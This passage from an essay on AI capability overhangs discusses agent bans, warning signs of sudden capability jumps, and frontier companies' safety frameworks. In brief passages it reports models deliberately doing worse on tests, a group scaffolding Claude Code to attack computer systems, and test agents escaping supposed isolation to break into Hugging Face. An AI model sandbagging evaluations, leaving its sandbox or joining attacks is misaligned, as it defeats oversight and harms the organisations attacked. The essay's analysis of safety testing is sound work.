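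A person still has to act on a non-agentic model's advice. If a model warns a bank that an attack will begin in three minutes and its staff need an hour to approve a response, the warning comes too late. The bank could let the system respond automatically, but that would turn the tool into an agent.

This defence also works only if people use the tools, and most ChatGPT users leave much of its ability unused. A society could have excellent predictors for years while its hospitals and water companies kept relying on old methods. Drexler's argument therefore depends on how well the people who would have to respond to an agent use the tools, which may lag far behind the abilities of the best model.

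### Pressure to turn tools into agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that developers won't be content with tools for long, because a system that acts is worth more than one that only advises. Relying on people to approve or carry out each step is slow and expensive. If one pump repair company needs a technician's approval for each step and its competitor doesn't, the competitor can repair more pumps at a lower price.

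Gwern's other argument was that agents also become better predictors. An agent can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think about a question. A tool that can't make these choices learns more slowly with the same computing power. Jin and colleagues' proof, which relied on deliberate exploration, also supports this argument.

Economic pressure makes a ban on agents hard to maintain, especially when one country or company expects another to break it. The learning advantage makes a ban less dangerous while it lasts, because predictors would improve more slowly without agents and so build up a smaller overhang. This slower improvement is why models reached only 130 in the example.

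Bengio disputes part of the second argument. He said that a predictor can learn from records of any agent's actions without acting itself, and can estimate which experiment would teach scientists the most. But someone has to carry out the experiment, and choosing a long series of experiments comes close to planning.

Other critics think people will build agents from predictors without meaning to. A pump company might first show the predictor's figures to its technicians. To save time, it could then let the software schedule whichever repair has the highest figure, and later let it order parts and try again when a repair fails. The software would then be an agent, running the five-step loop from the pump example.

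A predictor can influence events even without a scaffold. If voters trust a forecast so much that they elect whoever it names, a forecast of victory for either candidate would come true, so the choice of forecast would decide the election. Bengio and colleagues propose having the predictor estimate the effects of publishing each answer, and letting explicit rules that people can inspect choose between self-fulfilling answers.

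If converting a non-agentic model into an agent is as easy as these critics believe, a large overhang would be hard to build up, because crude agents would keep appearing during a ban. They would close part of the gap and show people what the models could do. If conversion takes long and expensive training, agents made by accident would close little of the gap, but one person also couldn't close it suddenly by adding a planning loop. A ban creates the greatest risk of a jump when conversion is easy for someone who knows how and the ban is strict enough to stop nearly everyone from trying.

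Strict enforcement would be difficult. Christiano argued in the discussion of his post that a ban on reinforcement learning would leave other ways to build an agent, such as searching for actions that a model predicts will earn a high reward. Blocking them all would require monitoring how people use AI, as well as how companies train it. He thought a limit on model size would be much easier to enforce. DeepSeek, for example, spent far more on its base model than on its reasoning training, and many companies could pay for similar reasoning training without attracting attention.

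## Warning signs that a jump is near

A ban on agents would be hard to enforce, but checking how much unused ability existing models have is easier. Researchers could watch for six signs that an overhang is growing. None measures the overhang directly, so each can appear when no jump is coming, or fail to appear before one.

### Better predictions without better agents

While an overhang builds up in a field, models keep getting better at prediction but agents stay on their old trend. To look for this, a tester scores each new model's predictions on material it did not train on, and records how well agents do in the same field. The two scores have different units, so the tester converts each into years of progress at that score's earlier rate.

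One warning sign is that base models improve faster than their past trend while agents do not, and OpenAI's figures currently show this. Between February and November 2026, its base models got over four years ahead of their earlier trend in predicting the company's code, while agents' time horizons on software tasks stayed close to their own earlier trend.

Better prediction may not help a planner, though. Much of any program is routine, and a model that gets better at predicting brackets and variable names will score higher without getting better at fixing bugs. A tester could reduce this problem by scoring only the lines where a programmer had to make a real decision.

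This sign also depends on change, so it can't reveal an overhang that built up earlier, for example if predictors got far ahead of agents three years ago and have barely improved since.

### Accurate forecasts of what actions would do

A planner needs to know what its actions would cause, often many steps later. A tester can get the predictor's probability that a sequence of actions will succeed, have people or a simulator carry it out, and compare the forecast with the result. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so a lower score is better.

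In the pump example, last year's predictor gave every plan a 0.20 chance of success, for an expected Brier score of 0.16. The new predictor's nine correct figures lower the score only to about 0.12, but they let the loop raise its success rate from 0.20 to 0.70.

The average can also hide a serious mistake. Suppose the predictor rates a thousand plans and gives the highest rating, 0.80, to one that is sure to fail. Its average score worsens by only 0.0006, yet the loop picks that plan every time. The tester should also carry out the plans that the predictor rates highest and count how many succeed.

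Repeating the test for sequences of 1, 10 and 100 steps shows how many steps ahead the predictor still does better than always guessing the average success rate. If that number rises from 10 to 100 between one model and the next, planners may soon manage much longer jobs. The sequences have to include actions that people rarely take, because a predictor trained on maintenance logs may do well on technicians' usual choices and badly on everything else.

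Even perfect forecasts of each step don't guarantee a capable agent. The rules of Go determine the exact effect of every move, but knowing them isn't enough to play well. Most of the language models given an exact simulator did worse with it than without it.

### Scores that keep rising with more planning

The planning-budget test is the most direct of the six. The tester keeps the model and the planner the same and gives the planner 1, 10 and 100 times as much computation per task. In this invented example, two models try the same 100 tasks.

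| Planning budget | Tasks Model A solves | Tasks Model B solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 22 | 35 |
| 100 | 23 | 55 |

The two models score the same at the smallest planning budget. With a hundred times more planning, Model A improves very little, while Model B nearly triples its score and is still improving. Each tenfold increase in budget roughly doubles Model B's odds of success (tasks solved divided by tasks failed), from 0.25 to 0.54 and then to 1.22. If these trends continued, Model B would solve about 73 tasks at 1,000 times the smallest budget, and Model A would solve 23 or 24.

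An agent using Model B gains more from extra planning because the model's predictions are good enough that comparing more plans keeps turning up better ones. How quickly that gain arrives depends on why planning gets cheaper. If the price of computation fell fourfold every year, an agent that can now afford only the smallest budget could afford the largest in a little over three years. If someone instead invented a planner that found equally good plans with a hundredth of the computation, the agent could complete all 35 extra tasks as soon as it used that planner.

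The tester also has to know how much computation ordinary agents use. If those agents plan with 100 times the smallest budget, they already have this gain.

A model's score can rise with a larger budget because of lucky guesses. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and a program checks each one, it has a 63% chance of solving the task within 100 attempts. Few real jobs come with such a program, and many don't allow 100 attempts. Testers can check for lucky guesses by giving a much weaker model the same budget and seeing whether its score rises too. Model A's rise from 20 to 23 could also be chance, since the standard error of a score near 20 out of 100 is about four tasks.

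A flat curve shows only that this planner gets little from more computation. Suppose Model A's planner makes 100 attempts at each task and then has the model choose the best one. A correct attempt might exist for 60 tasks, but the model might recognise it in only 23. Adding a reliable checker would then raise the score from 23 to 60 in a day. Testers can detect this weakness by counting the tasks on which any attempt succeeded. They have no such check for planners or training methods that nobody has invented yet.

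### One model in many scaffolds

If a model does far better in its best scaffold than in the ones most people use, its users are leaving ability unused. A tester can measure this gap by running the model on the same tasks in several scaffolds and subtracting the median score from the best. For example, stronger models built 57 scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, and the best one scored 15 points higher than the average one.

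Part of the difference between the best scaffold and the average one is luck. If 57 scaffolds were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of three points, the best would still score about seven points above the average. Choosing the best scaffold on half of the tasks and reporting its score on the other half removes most of this error.

The usual scaffold may also be a poor match for a particular model. OpenCode, for example, could not read the fine-tuned Qwen model's commands. The spread between scaffolds then shows how much a poor match lowers performance, but the model was already using the ability in the scaffold it had trained in.

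The choice of scaffolds also matters. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on AI governance, that basic tools and prompts help less as models improve, while complex systems that coordinate many steps can help more. A tester who tries only basic scaffolds could therefore see the spread shrink while the best attainable score rises further above the scores they measure.

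### Outsiders who beat the developer

Another sign is that outsiders get more out of a model than its developer did, which can happen because a developer can't try every scaffold. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch agent leaderboards, such as GAIA and SWE-bench, along with code-sharing sites and social media. If outsiders beat the developer's results by a large margin within days of a model's release, that suggests the developer missed something easy.

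Outsiders sometimes win by using much more computation on each task or by tuning a scaffold to one benchmark, so a fair comparison needs equal computation and new tasks. Public scores also leave out the groups that governments most want to know about, because those groups have no reason to post their results. In autumn 2025, for example, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code to attack computer systems.

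### Cheaper ways to catch up

The last sign is a fall in the cost of matching the best agent by making small additions to a weaker model. Suppose a team starts each year from the best free model, and matching the leading agent costs it $8 million the first year, $4 million the second, $2 million the third and $125,000 the fourth. The last drop is sixteenfold, which would have taken four years at the earlier rate of halving every year.

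Goemans and colleagues describe two cases in which extra computation during use made up for a weaker model. With a technique called recursive self-aggregation, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3, a stronger model overall, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

The cost of matching an existing agent normally falls as methods spread, so only an unusually fast fall is a possible warning sign. Catching up is also easier than moving ahead, because a team can train a small model on the output of a stronger one that someone has already built.

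### Would the signs have worked before?

The addition of search to Go networks and the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024 offer rough tests of warning signs. The Go case is partly hypothetical, because Go programs already used tree search before anyone had strong networks. The question there is what a tester would have seen in a network trained only on human games.

| Sign | Go network without search | Language models before September 2024 |
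|---|---|---|
| Better predictions, same agents | Yes: it predicted experts' moves well but played much less well | No: log-perplexity on code had barely moved since GPT-4 |
| Accurate forecasts of actions | Yes, but the rules had been exact for decades | No long-horizon record |
| Gains from more planning | Yes: search makes such networks much stronger | No: extra computation did little |
| Spread between scaffolds | Yes, if one counts search as a scaffold | Partly: additions helped with single questions but little with long jobs |
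| Outsiders ahead | No record | No: OpenAI released the first reasoning model |
| Cheaper catching up | No record | No: DeepSeek's cheap version came four months later |

The warning signs work well in Go, where the right planner was already known and the tester only had to turn it on. Search raised AlphaGo Zero's rating by more than 2,000 points, a gain that any budget test would have detected.

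Such tests do badly with reasoning models. Goemans and colleagues report that giving earlier language models more computation during use did not help much, which is partly why reasoning models did not appear sooner. Reinforcement learning then made models much better at using the extra computation. A tester in early 2024 would have found a curve like Model A's and might have concluded that little untapped ability was left. Later that year, o1 far outscored GPT-4o in mathematics.

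The record also contains at least three false alarms. Perfect knowledge of the rules of Go was available for decades before any program played well. AutoGPT attracted enormous interest within weeks but rarely finished long tasks. The spread in the fine-tuned Qwen model's scores came from a scaffold that could not parse the format of its commands. The recent surge in prediction on code could become a fourth false alarm, or the first clear case of that sign preceding a jump.

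We can't calculate a false-alarm rate from three false alarms, because nobody has recorded every time one of these signs appeared and what followed. Both cases in the table involve gains that people already knew were large, so we can't use them to estimate how often a sign appears and no large gain follows.

### How much room developers leave for later gains

Companies test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, before they release them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies, most of which set thresholds for dangerous abilities and check test results against those thresholds. Because people may later find ways to make a model perform better than it did in testing, a company needs to act while the measured ability is still some distance below the threshold.

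Anthropic's 2023 policy put numbers on this margin by calling for 1% of compute to go to elicitation and for a sixfold buffer. The company dropped both in October 2024 because it had found that specific methods go out of date and that the science of testing could not yet support a precise buffer. The sixfold buffer also looks small beside the gains that Davidson and colleagues catalogued in 2023. In terms of training computation, it would have covered one fivefold gain, but not a twentyfold gain or two fivefold gains that multiplied together.

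Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a new full assessment when a model had improved in risky areas as much as it would from a fourfold increase in training computation, or when six months of new fine-tuning and scaffolding methods had accumulated. Anthropic counted months because it had no better measure of those methods' effect. Testers had to consider the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts that a realistic attacker could use, and to leave a safety margin in case someone modified or stole the model in the months after testing. They also informally forecast how much elicitation methods would improve before the next round of tests.

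Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026, and the latest version, in effect since July, contains neither trigger. The company now publishes a report on the risks of all its public models every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish an extra analysis when it deploys a significantly more capable or riskier model. A new scaffold for an old model does not require one, so a large elicitation gain could go without a public assessment for up to six months.

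One threshold in the 2026 policy comes close to defining a jump. It applies if AI progress doubles in speed, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have before, and if AI systems doing AI research could plausibly be a substantial cause. The same jump caused by a new planner that people invented would not meet the threshold.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) builds a safety margin into its tests. Testers try to use suitable scaffolds and enough computation to estimate what people are likely to build with the model. An "alert threshold" is meant to warn the company that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. The company may test more often if rapid progress makes its "safety buffer" too small, but the framework doesn't specify the buffer's size. In April 2026 the company added lower "tracked" levels for some risks, which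 should produce earlier warnings. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* supports the lower levels but criticizes the framework for still relying on the company's own judgment.

OpenAI treats one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes this rule in the company's 2025 policy, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) repeats it. If a model deliberately does worse on tests than in real use, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires testers to find a way around the behaviour or assume a conservative upper bound.

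The *Frontier Governance Framework* calls for "appropriate safety margins" without giving a number, but OpenAI may treat a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company applied this rule to its Astra model. Within a month, OpenAI had placed Astra at its highest level of cyber risk.

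The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI adds a duty to keep monitoring models after release, according to Goemans and colleagues. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is also its public summary of how it follows the code. A framework text that METR (2025) posted uses similar terms. It requires estimates of when the developer may reach higher levels of risk, and state-of-the-art elicitation so that tests don't underestimate a model. It also calls for "appropriate" margins but doesn't specify their size.

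### Forecasting gains that don't come from the model

Without a number, a company can't tell whether its margin is large enough. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, propose forecasting the overhang. They argue that governments and companies concentrate too much on what a model can do when training ends, and they divide later improvements into three kinds:

- **Inference gain** comes from spending more computation when the model is in use.
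- **Systems gain** comes from additions such as tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose.
- **Asset gain** comes from combining the model with something its developer doesn't have, such as classified data or special equipment.

The planning-budget test measures inference gain and comparing scaffolds measures systems gain, but none of the six signs covers asset gain, which could matter a great deal for world models. A pump manufacturer with private records of every failure might quickly turn a mediocre predictor of pumps into an excellent one. Goemans and colleagues cite an estimate from Davidson and colleagues that specialised data can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation would.

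One forecasting proposal starts with "nowcasting", measuring the current gap between a base model and its enhanced versions. Researchers would then forecast how that gap will grow, to give early warning that a model may cross a dangerous threshold.

They consider inference gain the most promising to forecast, because researchers have begun to find regular relationships between computation and performance. Systems gain is harder to extrapolate, though researchers can measure how much various additions have helped. Asset gain is hard to measure even in the present, since the people who hold the assets rarely share them. They admit that companies can't yet rely on such forecasts for safety decisions.

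In an earlier attempt, *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried to forecast these gains in terms of equivalent training computation, and warned that their write-up contained a lot of guesswork.

Forecasts of inference gain share the main weakness of the planning-budget test. Anyone who extended the curves from early 2024 would have predicted small gains, because those curves came from models that had not yet learned to reason at length. A forecast would have to allow for changes in elicitation method as well as in budget, and there have been few changes in method to learn from.

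Goemans and colleagues also respond to the objection that the base model still limits what any scaffold can do. They accept that most impressive scaffolds have used leading models, but they worry that more people will be able to do dangerous things as ordinary models improve, even if the best agents continue to depend on the best models.

They also suggest that testers ask how much someone with a given budget and amount of time could get out of a model, which is a more practical question than what its absolute limit is. For the overhang claim, this means running the same test for a student with a week, a company with a year, and a government with money and secret data.

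### Testing a predictor without building a dangerous agent

A laboratory that builds only predictors, as LawZero intends to, can still measure some of these signs without a planner. It can test how well its predictor forecasts the effects of actions that people choose and carry out. It can also compare its predictor's scores with the results of agents that other companies have built in the same field.

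The planning-budget test needs a planner, but the planner doesn't have to act. It can write a plan for each task and stop, and experts who don't know the budget can mark the plans. Alternatively, the laboratory can run the planner on puzzles in a simulator with no connection to other computers. Marking written plans wouldn't measure the planner's ability to notice and recover from mistakes, which long jobs depend on.

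Another approach is to build real agents only from weak predictors. The post *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends testing smaller, weaker models to forecast how stronger ones will do. A laboratory could attach a planner to a series of small predictors, measure how the gain from planning grows as prediction improves, and estimate the gain for its strongest predictor without adding a planner to it. The estimate should use the reliability of single steps, because success on long jobs can stay near zero through the whole series of small models and then rise steeply.

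A strict ban on building agents is the policy most likely to create a large overhang, and it would also remove half the signs of one. Scaffold comparisons, catch-up costs and outsiders' results all depend on people building agents, and under a ban hardly anyone would do so, at least in public.

Testing for an overhang is itself risky, because the planner that a laboratory writes to measure the overhang is the same component that would release it. Goemans and colleagues note that a scaffold, unlike a proprietary model, spreads freely once people know how to build it. Even if the laboratory kept the code secret, rivals would learn from a result like Model B's where a small investment in agents would bring the largest gains.

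An agent can also do harm while it is being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported the following month that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident as evidence of the growing risks from more capable AI systems. A first test of a strong predictor with a good planner would be more dangerous than most tests, because nobody would have seen the combination act before.

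A laboratory can limit the danger by starting with small budgets. In the example, Model B was already 13 tasks ahead of Model A at 10 times the smallest budget, a lead of about twice the standard error of the difference. This suggests that Model B has more unused ability, without running either model at 100 times the smallest budget.
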